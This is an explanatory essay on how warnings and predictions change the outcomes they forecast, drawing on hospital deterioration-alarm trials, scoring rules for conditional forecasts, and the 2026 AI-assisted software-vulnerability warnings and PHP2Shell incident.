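| Year | Records used for training | Predicted risk with the sign | Alarm | Patients with the sign who deteriorate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Before the alarm | 30% | Yes | 60 |
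| 2 | Year 1 | 6% | No | 300 |
| 3 | Year 2 | 30% | Yes | 60 |

Keeping the old records in the training data only delays the error. With one year of ordinary care and one year of extra treatment, the average risk is 18% and the alarm still sounds. After twelve years of extra treatment, the average falls below 8% and the alarm stops. In a real hospital, staff might keep treating patients with the sign out of habit, which would reduce the harm.

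The 6% is a correct forecast for a patient whom staff will treat because of the alarm, but it shouldn't be used to decide whether to sound the alarm, because that decision depends on the risk without the extra treatment. Lenert and colleagues therefore recommend building the treatment into the model. Balcarcel and colleagues agree, and want models that predict a patient's outcome under a specified treatment.

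Better statistics cannot always supply that prediction. If staff treated everyone with the danger sign, the recent records contain no untreated patients from whom to estimate the risk. If staff treated only some, they probably chose the ones who looked sickest, and the records may not show what the staff saw, so the treatment could look useless or even harmful. To retrain safely, a hospital needs either strong assumptions about how staff chose whom to treat or some patients whose treatment was decided at random.

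### Accurate models that harm patients

A model can also keep its measured accuracy while the decisions based on it make patients worse off. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to people with terminal cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for patients likely to live longest. Its model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, so patients with fast-growing tumours no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helped most.

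Suppose there are 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 40 of the first group and 60 of the second survive for six months, and the model's AUC is 0.60. Under the new policy, 20 more patients in the fast-growing group die within six months, so only 20 survive, while survival in the other group stays at 60. The AUC rises to 0.71 because the gap in survival between the groups has widened.

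The proof applies to a simple situation with one treatment and one yes-or-no fact about each patient. Before the model, staff treated everybody or nobody. Afterwards they treat only the group with the higher predicted chance of the outcome, while the mix of patients stays the same. If the outcome is a good one, such as survival, and the treatment helps both groups, the AUC cannot fall. Some patients are better off if the hospital used to treat nobody, but if it used to treat everybody, some now lose an effective treatment.

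Alarms direct treatment to patients with a high chance of a bad outcome. If the treatment works, it narrows the gap in outcomes between these patients and the rest, which lowers the AUC. Patients benefit if nobody got the extra treatment before. But if nurses used to check every patient closely and now check only those the alarm selects, the AUC falls because the unselected patients do worse.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a similar result about calibration. A model is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts, for instance to 30% of the patients to whom it gives a 30% risk. If a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, the event rate in each group has not changed. The hospital must either have treated patients as before or have changed the treatment only where it made no difference. A model that stays perfectly calibrated has been useless for deciding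 treatment.

Real hospitals are more complicated than this because doctors already treat some patients and not others, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave those cases to later work. But in their simulations, some harmful models had a stable or rising AUC even when the treatment effects were of ordinary size. They also note that American and European drug regulators plan to monitor medical AI mainly by its predictive performance.

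Retraining can entrench this kind of harm. In an example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model estimates a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient goes without it and dies. After several years of such refusals, the retrained model estimates a 0% chance. When a hospital silences an alarm by mistake, the harm returns and somebody may notice. Here, ECMO could improve enough to save these patients, but the hospital's records would not show it because these patients never receive it.

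A vendor still can't blame every poor score on successful treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that a beneficial response might explain disappointing results such as the Epic model's, which is possible in principle but unlikely to be the main reason. By the scorecard formula for the apparent hit rate, an alarm that truly caught 80% of cases would appear to catch only a third if the response prevented about 88% of those it caught. Sepsis alarms mostly lead doctors to treat sepsis sooner, and a patient treated early still counts as having had it.

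### Signal, response and benefit

A hospital alarm can fail because it flags the wrong patients, because staff ignore it, or because their response does not help the patient. A full test therefore has to check for each of these failures separately. Three research designs do this to different degrees.

| Design | Signal: does the alarm identify danger? | Response: do staff act on it? | Benefit: does the action help? |
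| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silent running | Yes | No | No |
| Staggered introduction | Yes, if software also scores patients at hospitals still waiting | Yes, if records show what staff did | Yes, if nothing else changed at the same time |
| Random assignment | Yes, among patients whose alerts stay hidden | Yes | Yes |

In silent running, software calculates and stores the scores, but no one treating the patients sees them. Because the alerts cannot change anyone's care, the apparent precision and hit rate equal the true ones. Doctors still treat patients who look ill, so silent running measures the danger that remains under ordinary care, which is the right baseline for a hospital deciding whether to add an alarm.

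Silent running on live patients also reveals practical faults that tests on old records miss, such as a laboratory result that arrives after the software needed it. *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice*, an editorial introducing a collection of papers, notes that most of the papers did not get as far as silent running or a prospective trial.

Good results from running an alarm silently do little to answer the other two questions. *Prioritising deteriorating patients using time-to-event analysis* reports a model with an AUC of 0.97 for the next 12 hours, but cautions that this does not guarantee it will be useful on a ward. Staff may lack the time to respond. Nurses may also feel pressure not to call for help when a patient is below the alert threshold, so an alarm can affect the care of patients who never trigger it.

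Alarms can fail because staff ignore them. Escobar and colleagues describe a study by Bedoya and colleagues of an automated early-warning score that made no difference to deaths or intensive-care admissions. Frontline nurses had largely ignored the score, and the number of alerts frustrated staff. The result is good evidence against installing the alarm in the same way elsewhere, but almost no evidence about whether a prompt response would have saved patients. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* lists other reasons for failure, including alerts that arrive too late, that nobody is clearly responsible for, or that staff can't feasibly act on.

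### Staggered introduction at 19 hospitals

Kaiser Permanente introduced its alarm at 19 California hospitals, one after another, between August 2016 and February 2019. Escobar and colleagues compared patients who triggered an alert at hospitals with the alarm to patients who would have triggered one at hospitals still waiting for it. They identified the second group by running the model on the waiting hospitals' records, much as in silent running.

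The alerts went to nurses working remotely rather than to the wards' screens. These nurses checked each patient's record and contacted a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who examined the patient and called the doctor. The doctor could start a rescue plan, arrange palliative care, or do both.

Patients reached the alarm threshold in 43,949 of 548,838 hospital stays. The alarm was running for 15,487 of these. Within 30 days of reaching the threshold, 15.8% of those patients had died, compared with 20.4% where the alarm was not yet running. After adjusting for severity of illness, time trends and other differences, Escobar and colleagues estimated that the alarm lowered the risk of death by 16% (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%) and prevented about 520 deaths a year (interval 209 to 831).

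A response of that size saves many people but lowers the alarm's apparent precision as a predictor of death by only about a sixth. If 3% of a vendor's alarms precede a death, the vendor could use this effect to argue that the true figure is 3.6%, but not that it is 60%. Treatment may prevent lesser harms, such as a drop in blood pressure, much more often.

The study has two main weaknesses. First, only the first three hospitals received the alarm in random order. Managers chose the order for the rest, mainly by where their installation teams could go next. Second, the raw death rate among these patients fell at all 19 hospitals after the alarm arrived, but it would also have fallen if care had been improving everywhere. The adjustment for time trends corrects for this only if its assumptions are right.

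Escobar and colleagues also could not find what staff had done differently. Treatments and measurements of vital signs were about the same with and without the alarm, so they could not rule out that a general change in the hospitals' culture explained the result. Among patients who never reached the threshold, the risk of death was only 3% lower with the alarm, and the confidence interval included no difference. This is some evidence against a general improvement, which should have helped these patients too unless it mainly affected the care of very sick patients. It is also some evidence that nurses did not neglect these patients to answer alerts about others.

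The comparison tests the whole programme, which included round-the-clock rapid-response nurses with no regular patients. Kaiser Permanente (2020) gives some of the credit to workflow and cooperation among staff. A hospital that bought only the software could not expect the same result.

Investigators can remove much of the doubt about rollout order by randomizing it. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues did this in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (2025), a trial on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. Wards switched on a sepsis alert in random order until all of them had it. Among 60,055 patients, the adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). This reduction is very close to Kaiser's figure, and the random order makes it harder to attribute the reduction to the managers' choices.

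### Random assignment of alerts

In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) randomised individual patients instead of hospitals and found no benefit from the alerts. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that causes no symptoms and that doctors often miss. Software at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island checked for a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, and randomly assigned each patient who had one to one of two groups. For half the patients, a pop-up appeared whenever a doctor or another clinician who could order treatment opened the record. For the other half, the software logged the alert without showing it.

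The trial included 6,030 patients. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the silent group had a worse injury, had needed dialysis or had died. The relative risk was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). Wilson and colleagues had decided beforehand that a reduction of about 20% would justify interrupting doctors. Their result makes even a 10% reduction unlikely.

The alert identified the condition fairly well, because a blood test largely defines it, but it changed treatment only slightly. Within a day, doctors ordered a fluid drip for 38% of the alert group and 35% of the silent group, and they asked for a kidney specialist equally often in both. The alert did not benefit patients, perhaps because few treatments for the condition have proved effective and the alert contained no advice specific to the patient. The trial does not rule out a benefit from an alert that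 gets doctors to stop a particular harmful drug.

At the two hospitals without teaching programmes, which had 765 patients between them, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance in a single planned comparison (P = 0.003), and the death rate without alerts matched the hospitals' earlier rate. But Wilson and colleagues, who had planned to compare hospitals, divided them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. At the four teaching hospitals, the death rate was slightly lower with alerts, and the investigators found no treatment that explained the extra deaths at the other two. The alert also changed care so little that a near doubling of deaths is hard to believe. The result is a good reason to repeat the comparison, but weak evidence that alerts kill people.

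When a trial randomises patients, the same doctors treat both groups. An alert about one patient may remind a doctor to check the next patient's kidneys, which makes the groups more alike. Investigators can avoid this problem by randomising whole wards, though Wilson and colleagues found no sign that the alert's effect changed as doctors gained experience with it.

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues took that approach in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (2025). They randomised 74 hospital units in two American health systems and tested an alarm based on how nurses record their observations, since worried nurses check on patients more and write more notes. Over 60,893 hospital stays, the risk of death at any given time was 36% lower in units with the alarm (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%). This is more than twice the effect at Kaiser, so the trial needs repeating before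 anyone relies on the size of the effect.

The risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care rose by 25% in the units with the alarm. At Kaiser, where deaths also fell, intensive-care admissions went down. Many deterioration models, including Kaiser's, treat an unplanned transfer as a harm to predict, but staff also transfer patients in response to alerts. If a nurse moves a patient because the alarm sounded, the alarm is recorded as correct even if the patient would have been fine on the ward. Evaluators should therefore judge these alarms by deaths or lasting injury, because staff do not choose those outcomes in response to an alert.

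### When withholding an alarm is defensible

Wilson and colleagues did not ask their patients for consent. Wilson explains in *The challenge of minimal risk in e-alert trials* (The BMJ, 2021) that consent could be waived only if the trial did not infringe patients' rights or welfare, was impractical to run with consent, and carried no more than minimal risk. Asking for consent would have meant telling patients in the silent group about their kidney injury and then asking them not to mention it to their doctors. The ethics board accepted that an alert must carry minimal risk if it only gathered facts already in the record.

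The deaths at the two non-teaching hospitals cast doubt on that assumption and exposed a gap in the monitoring. Outside experts found no significant harm when they examined the results halfway through, but the two hospitals had not yet enrolled any patients, and the analysis did not break down the results by hospital. Wilson concludes in *Researchers and IRBs reconsider minimal risk after trial results* that it can be hard to know what is minimal risk without data.

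A serious objection to withholding an alert is that it seems worse than withholding an unproven drug, because the hospital's computer has already identified a sick patient and the investigators have blocked the message to the doctor. Withholding the alert would be indefensible if investigators already had good evidence that it saved lives, or if they hid the underlying blood test. In the kidney trial, doctors could still see the creatinine result and treat the patient as they liked. The patients without alerts did no worse overall, and at two hospitals they were more likely to survive. The trial was testing whether alerts help patients, so people who object to it can't just assume that withholding them does harm.

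Wilson also points out that hospitals can use an alert on every patient without real oversight, yet may struggle to get approval to study it rigorously. The alert poses the same risk to patients either way, but only the trial would reveal it. This is a strong argument for reviewing alerts before general use, and for letting trials go ahead with safety checks at each hospital.

The successful trials make it harder to justify withholding an alarm from some patients in order to test it. A hospital with the same sepsis alert and similar staffing to the Saudi hospitals should not deny the alert to half its patients to repeat the result. If the alarm or the staffing is different, it is still uncertain whether the alarm would help. When a hospital group cannot install an alarm everywhere at once, some patients have to wait anyway, so choosing the order at random adds little to their risk. Regulators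 who cannot respond to an alert about AI delegation everywhere at once could likewise stagger their responses in random order.

Hospitals with a proven alarm still need some patients without it to retrain the model safely. One compromise is to randomise alerts only for patients close to the threshold, say those with a predicted risk between 6% and 10%. Doctors have the least reason to expect these patients to benefit from an alert, so withholding it does the least harm, and the results would help the hospital decide whether to move the threshold. The results would not show what happens to a patient with a risk of 40% and no alert. For that, the hospital would have to rely on records from before the alarm, which become a less accurate guide as treatment changes.

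## Forecasting the outcome under each response

A hospital that retrains its alarm on treated patients confuses patients' risk when treated with their risk when untreated. Publishing a single probability of harm invites the same confusion. In some cases, any single probability would be wrong once published.

### Forecasts that cannot be right

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example based on Covid-19. A forecaster publishes the probability of a large outbreak. Officials impose social distancing if the probability is above 50% and otherwise do nothing. The outbreak always happens unless officials impose distancing, which always prevents it.

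If the forecaster publishes a probability above 50%, officials act and there is no outbreak, so the correct probability was 0%. If the forecaster publishes 50% or less, officials do nothing and the outbreak happens, so the correct probability was 100%. Any forecast is therefore wrong by at least 50 percentage points, even though the forecaster knows exactly how the virus and the officials will behave.

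The difficulty comes from the officials' sudden switch at 50%. Suppose instead that people take more precautions the higher the published probability, *F*, so that:

probability of harm = 0.8 − 0.6*F*

With a forecast of zero, nobody takes precautions and the risk is 80%. If the forecaster publishes 80%, people take precautions and the risk falls to 32%. A forecast of 50% lowers the risk from 80% to 50%, so it is self-consistent, meaning that it is still correct after people have reacted to it.

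Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, used a theorem about continuous functions to show that a public prediction can prove correct even when people believe it and act on it. For a single probability, the true risk cannot be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so if the risk changes without jumps as the forecast rises, the two must be equal at some point. However, Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

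How often this matters depends on who responds. A reader of the essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* commented that cases with no correct forecast are pathological and unlike predicting degrees of global warming. That seems right when millions of households respond, each with its own threshold for alarm. It is less convincing when one cabinet decides whether to close the schools. Even then, a forecaster who doesn't know the cabinet's threshold can often find a self-consistent forecast, because as far as the forecaster can tell, the chance that the cabinet will act rises gradually with the number forecast.

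A forecaster might also find the number by trial and error, publishing each observed risk as the next forecast. In the smooth example, a forecast of 80% leads to a risk of 32%. Publishing 32% leads to a risk of 61%, and the next rounds give 44% and 54%, gradually approaching 50%. The forecasts converge because raising the forecast by 10 points lowers the risk by only 6. If it lowered the risk by more than 10, the errors would grow instead. A forecaster can't use this method for a threat that comes only once.

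### What a self-consistent forecast leaves out

The forecaster who publishes 50% will be well calibrated, since harm follows half the time. But a reader cannot tell from the number that the risk would have been 80% without a warning, or that stronger precautions could cut it to 20%. A threat with a 50% risk whatever anybody does would get the same forecast, even though precautions against it would be useless.

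The number can also become wrong if readers misunderstand it. An official who takes 50% to be the risk before any precautions may decide that the existing precautions can stop, which would raise the risk. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* describes a similar worry among climate scientists, that if their predictions account for the measures society will take, people will relax and not take them.

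A conditional forecast avoids both problems by giving a separate probability for each response. In the outbreak example, the forecaster would publish two probabilities, 100% if officials do nothing and 0% if they impose distancing, and would be right whichever they chose. Projections of global temperature under different emissions levels have this form, as did Report 9's projections of Covid-19 deaths.

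Conditional forecasts can also show what people disagree about. Suppose two people agree that an AI disaster has a 60% chance without strict regulation and a 5% chance with it. One thinks strict regulation is 90% likely and puts the overall risk at about 10%. The other thinks it is 20% likely and puts the overall risk at 49%. They disagree only about what governments will do, even though their overall estimates make them seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is. The essay suggests that hidden assumptions of this kind explain at least some of the wide gap between published estimates of AI risk.

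### The causal condition

A conditional forecast works only if the probability of harm under a given response doesn't depend on what the forecaster published. Boeken and colleagues show that this condition holds if the forecast affects the outcome only through the recorded response and if no unrecorded factor affects both the response and the outcome.

Covid-19 forecasts could easily break the first part of this condition. Suppose a forecaster predicts one number of deaths with a lockdown order and another without. A frightening forecast makes people stay at home even if no order comes, so the number of deaths without an order depends on how frightening the forecast was. The forecaster would have to record people's movements as well as the government's orders, and give a forecast for each combination.

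The risk of harm if officials act can also depend on what the forecaster publishes, even when the forecast affects the outcome only through the officials' decision. Suppose officials act if the forecast is alarming or if they have bad confidential reports from hospitals, and the reports are bad half the time. When officials act, the risk of harm is 40% if the reports are bad and 10% if they are good. After an alarming forecast, officials always act, so harm follows action 25% of the time. After a reassuring forecast, they act only when the reports are bad, so harm follows action 40% of the time. The forecaster can solve this problem by giving separate figures for good and bad reports, but only if the officials disclose the reports.

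Boeken and colleagues also prove a converse for a forecaster who knows only which things can affect which, and not how strongly. If the condition fails, at least one system with those same connections makes even a correct conditional forecast impossible. They admit that the condition may be hard to justify in practice.

They mention that a team forecasting Covid-19 in Germany and Poland avoided the problem by predicting only a short time ahead, before any new health measures could have much effect. Such forecasts leave people little time to prevent anything, which makes them easy to check but poor as warnings.

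### The branch nobody observes

Even when the causal condition holds, we can check only the forecast for the response that occurs. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) gives this as the reason ordinary scoring fails to make forecasters truthful when a decision depends on their forecasts.

The Brier score is a common way to score a probability forecast. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with harm counted as 1 and no harm as 0, so lower scores are better. When the forecast can't affect the event, forecasters get their lowest expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Scoring rules that reward honesty in this way are called proper.

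Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of harm is 30% if officials do nothing and 10% if they act. Action is expensive, so officials act only if the forecast shows a reduction of at least 40 percentage points. An honest forecast shows a reduction of 20 points, so they do nothing, and the expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the forecaster instead claims the risk without action is 90%, officials act. The score depends only on the honest figure of 10%, and the expected penalty falls to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

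The forecaster's exaggeration goes undetected because nobody sees what would have happened without action. It also improves the forecaster's score, since a 10% risk is easier to predict than a 30% risk. In the nine cases out of ten where no harm occurs, the forecaster can claim to have prevented an almost certain disaster.

Scoring can also reward a forecaster for talking officials out of a good choice. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Othman and Sandholm's *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), one option has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%, and the decision-maker picks whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster expects a penalty of 0.25, but a forecaster who claims the better option has only a 20% chance gets the worse option chosen and expects a penalty of 0.19.

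Letting several experts compete in a market does not necessarily help. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind two-fifths. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. The market pays experts for improving its forecast of the option the company chooses. If this expert reports both beliefs honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because they did not improve the wind forecast. If the expert reports honestly on solar but claims that wind cannot make a profit, the company chooses solar, and the expert expects to be paid for correcting the solar forecast.

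Othman and Sandholm proved that this is a general problem for a decision-maker who always takes the option with the best forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) restates their result that no scoring rule treating the options alike can strictly reward honesty about the chosen option without sometimes rewarding a lie about the others.

Boeken and colleagues prove a broader result for rules that score only the forecast for the response that occurred. Apart from trivial exceptions, such as giving everyone the same score, no such rule rewards honesty under every way that people might respond to a forecast, even if the causal condition holds. In one of their examples, the decision-maker takes the option with the 25% chance only if the forecaster gives it at least 40% and gives the other option no more than 40%. A forecaster who reports 40% for both has a lower expected penalty (0.21) than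 an honest one (0.25), even though both forecasts are wrong. Randomising is not enough by itself to fix this, because lying still has the lower expected penalty (0.22 against 0.24) when the decision-maker picks at random a third of the time.

### Weighting scores by the chance of each action

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, worked out what to add. The decision-maker reads the forecasts and gives every action some chance of being chosen, then picks one at random according to those chances. Once the outcome is known, the decision-maker scores the forecast for the chosen action and divides:

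weighted score = ordinary score / chance of the action taken

If there is a 5% chance that officials will do nothing, the score for the "do nothing" forecast counts 20 times when they do nothing. Since 0.05 × 20 = 1, the chance cancels out on average. The forecaster can expect the same total as if officials had tried every action once and scored all the forecasts, and so no longer gains anything by steering them towards one action. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting.

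Chen and colleagues also prove that a decision-maker who wants strict incentives for honesty about every action cannot rule any action out. If two experts disagree only about an action that officials will never take, any given report would earn both of them the same expected payment, so no payment rule can make each expert strictly prefer to report their own belief. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that officials can still approximate "pick the best" with a random rule that gives the most promising actions high probabilities.

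However, the weighting makes scores very noisy. Suppose two forecasters advise the same officials about the same threat, which has a 30% risk without action and a 10% risk with it. Both forecasters report 10% for action. For no action, one honestly reports 30% and the other exaggerates to 90%. The officials leave a 5% chance that they won't act.

In 95% of decisions, officials act and the two forecasters get identical scores. In 3.5%, officials do nothing and no harm follows, so the exaggerator's penalty is 20 × 0.81 = 16.2 and the honest forecaster's is 20 × 0.09 = 1.8. In the remaining 1.5%, officials do nothing and harm follows, so the exaggerator's penalty is 0.2 and the honest forecaster's is 9.8. On average, the honest forecaster does better by 0.36 per decision, but the difference has a standard deviation of about 2.9.

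The table shows how many independent decisions are needed before the honest forecaster's expected lead is twice its standard error, a common minimum for telling a real difference from luck.

| Chance of no action | Weight when it occurs | Decisions needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1 | about 9 |
| 50% | 2 | about 23 |
| 5% | 20 | about 260 |
| 1% | 100 | about 1,330 |

The decision-maker's budget also limits how small the chance of any action can be. Chen and colleagues show that the largest possible payment grows without bound as that chance approaches zero. Someone with a budget of $20,000, who might owe experts $1,000 before weighting, must give every action at least a 5% chance. The proof that experts will report honestly also assumes that they care only about their average payment, but real forecasters might worry more about the rare penalty multiplied by 20.

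### Decisions too grave to randomise

The method suits small, frequent decisions where nobody knows which action is better. In the kidney alert trial, for example, the software showed or hid each alert with equal probability, so each case would need a weight of only 2.

Randomly withholding an evacuation order to test a forecaster is indefensible. Suppose a flood has an 80% chance of killing 10,000 people if they stay and a 20% chance if officials order them to leave. A 5% chance of giving no order would cause 300 more deaths on average (0.05 × 0.6 × 10,000) than always giving it. One such decision would also provide almost no evidence about the forecaster's honesty.

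Officials would probably not keep their promise to randomise. Chen and colleagues say it is not credible that a manager using the method to choose between two software developers would sometimes hire the slower one, as the method requires. If forecasters expect officials to act even when the draw requires them not to, the real chance of no action is zero, and forecasters can safely exaggerate again.

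Boeken and colleagues propose rewarding the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker, which requires no randomising. In the earlier example, count harm as a loss of 1 and acting as a loss of 0.4. An honest forecast leads officials to do nothing, with an expected loss of 0.3. An exaggerated forecast leads them to act, with an expected loss of 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. Exaggerating therefore lowers the forecaster's expected reward under this scheme, although it improved the forecaster's Brier score.

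Paying forecasters by results does not by itself reward accuracy, because any two forecasts that lead to the same action earn the same. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a small Brier-type bonus for accuracy about the action taken. The bonus must be smaller than the difference in expected results between any two actions, or the forecaster might steer officials towards a worse action to earn it. To set the bonus, someone has to know that difference at least roughly, and officials must agree on how much they value the outcomes. That is much harder for a lockdown than for a marketing campaign.

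If officials only need to know what to do, they could ask for a recommendation instead of probabilities, though the public would then have no forecast to check. Chen and colleagues show in their 2014 paper that a decision-maker can pay a single expert so that the expert does best by naming the decision-maker's preferred action. This works without randomising for a broad class of preferences, including those of someone who wants the best average result.

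Boeken and colleagues' other proposal keeps the focus on accuracy. If the forecast for the observed response is *f* and the true probability is *p*, then:

expected Brier penalty = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term measures the forecaster's error, and the second measures how unpredictable the outcome is. In the earlier example, the exaggerator made no error about the action officials took, and lowered the penalty only by steering them to an action with a more predictable outcome. Officials could remove that advantage by scoring only the error.

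They don't know *p*, but they can estimate the error from several outcomes. If a share *s* of *n* places suffer harm under the same response, the estimated error of a forecast *f* is (*s* − *f*)² − *s*(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1). Suppose 3 of 10 towns suffer harm. A forecast of 10% has an estimated error of 0.017, and a forecast of 30% has one of −0.023. If the true probability is 30%, the actual errors are 0.04 and 0. The estimates are off because ten towns is a small sample, but they are right on average, which is all the proof requires.

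The method needs at least two independent outcomes under the same response, so it cannot score a single national epidemic. Outcomes in towns that infect each other do not meet this requirement because they are not independent.

Another solution is to make forecasters compete. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson considers two or more forecasters whose scores always sum to the same total, so that one gains only what the others lose. The decision-maker takes the action with the most favourable forecast from any of them. A forecaster then gains little by steering the decision towards a predictable outcome, because its rivals also find that outcome easier to predict. Hudson proves that in equilibrium, when no forecaster can gain by changing its forecast alone, the decision-maker takes the best action and the forecasts for that action are honest. The result may not hold if forecasters collude.

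Without randomisation, none of these methods penalises an exaggeration that leaves the decision unchanged. Suppose the risk is 80% without action and 20% with it, and officials would rightly act on those figures. A forecaster who raises the 80% to 99% gets the same score and can later claim to have prevented a near-certain disaster.

Officials could partly check the no-action figure by asking for separate forecasts for many towns before the warning goes out. A few towns will probably ignore the warning, and their outcomes will test the no-action forecasts. The causal condition applies here too. If a town ignores a flood warning because its engineers know the flood wall is sound, its dry streets will make the no-action forecasts look exaggerated even if they were right for every other town.

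## The software-flaw warnings of 2026

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic warned that AI models would soon help attackers find and exploit software flaws on a large scale. Over the following months, software companies repaired flaws in record numbers. By December attackers had not caused the mass break-ins that some experts had feared, and people were arguing about whether the industry had overreacted. The evidence still covers only a short period, but millions of computers never got the repairs, so investigators can see part of what happens without a response.

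### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, explained why the company would not release its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

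Anthropic claimed that the model could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It expected other developers, perhaps including careless ones, to have similar models soon, and said the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. Project Glasswing was its attempt to get the flaws repaired first. Anthropic gave the model to Apple, Google, Microsoft and other large companies, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

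Anthropic gave no probability or date for the harm, so nobody can score the forecast. The company also sells the model it warned about, though it gave up sales by withholding it. On 6 October it widened access to its most capable models, but only for qualifying security professionals.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in the partners' own software and other important programs. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, and it published how far each stage of the work had progressed.

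| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source projects, 22 May 2026 | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Flaws whose high or critical severity the checkers confirmed | 1,094 |
| Flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Flaws patched | 75 |

Six independent security firms did most of the checking. Of the reported flaws that were checked, 91% were real, which supports the claim that the model finds real flaws in large numbers. But the model overrated the severity of many, and the checkers confirmed its high or critical rating in only 62% of cases.

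Repair was much slower than discovery. Maintainers had patched 14% of the flaws reported to them, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time. Part of the delay was normal, since the usual deadline for a fix is 90 days. Anthropic conceded that it was adding work to an already overloaded system.

Large companies moved faster. According to Hackaday (2026), Microsoft fixed about 100 flaws a month on average in 2025. In 2026 it fixed nearly 1,000 in September, more than 1,400 in October and nearly 1,100 in November, which brought the year's total above 5,100. Microsoft credits AI tools for the increase. These totals measure effort, not how many attacks the fixes prevented. Administrators in every organisation that uses the software still have to test and install the fixes.

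### The PHP flaws of October

The most public test so far involved PHP, a programming language that runs around 70% of websites. In August two security companies, Calif and Wiz, separately found a pair of PHP flaws that were more than a decade old and could let an attacker take control of a server without a password. The flaws became known as PHP2Shell. Hindustan Times' *AI-powered hackers exploit PHP flaw as Europe takes government websites offline* reports that the companies used models from OpenAI and Google.

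The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development and has one full-time employee, had known of the underlying problem for two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). The Foundation planned a coordinated release of the fix, but details leaked, and Calif accidentally published a video of a working attack. The Foundation released the fix on 21 October, a day early.

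Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US National Security Agency told organisations to update immediately or take their systems offline until they could. Many went offline. Business Today's *What is PHP* lists Dutch government portals, the Port of Rotterdam, hospital websites and French local government sites, and reports that an American human-resources company warned customers of payroll disruption. London's Metropolitan Police, parts of Wikipedia and the Australian government site that carried the official guidance on the flaws also went offline.

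Attackers tried to use the flaws. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, counted millions of attempts. By 26 October, decoy machines that a Delft laboratory runs only to attract and record attacks had received more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

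Very few attempts are known to have succeeded. The main confirmed cases involve Palo Alto Networks firewalls, which use PHP in their administration pages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell* reports that the security company Dream found that a group with suspected links to the Chinese state attacked 240 firewalls in four countries on 23 and 24 October and took over 24 of them. The group then used its access to take over a management server in a network affiliated with the US government. Palo Alto Networks confirmed the findings on 29 October.

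### Whether the threat was overblown

Doubts began within two days. On 22 October, Germany's cyber security agency called the flaws harder to exploit than expected, and German, Dutch and Japanese officials said no attempt had worked, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). The next day, dozens of experts gave a similar account in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026). Most of the attack programs in circulation worked only in laboratory conditions, and some did not work at all.

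About three weeks after the patch, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported that some experts considered the threat overblown. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 blamed headline figures that counted exposed servers and attempted attacks, neither of which shows how many servers attackers took over. The consultant Daniel Card thought the real problem was poor information, which left people unable to judge their own risk.

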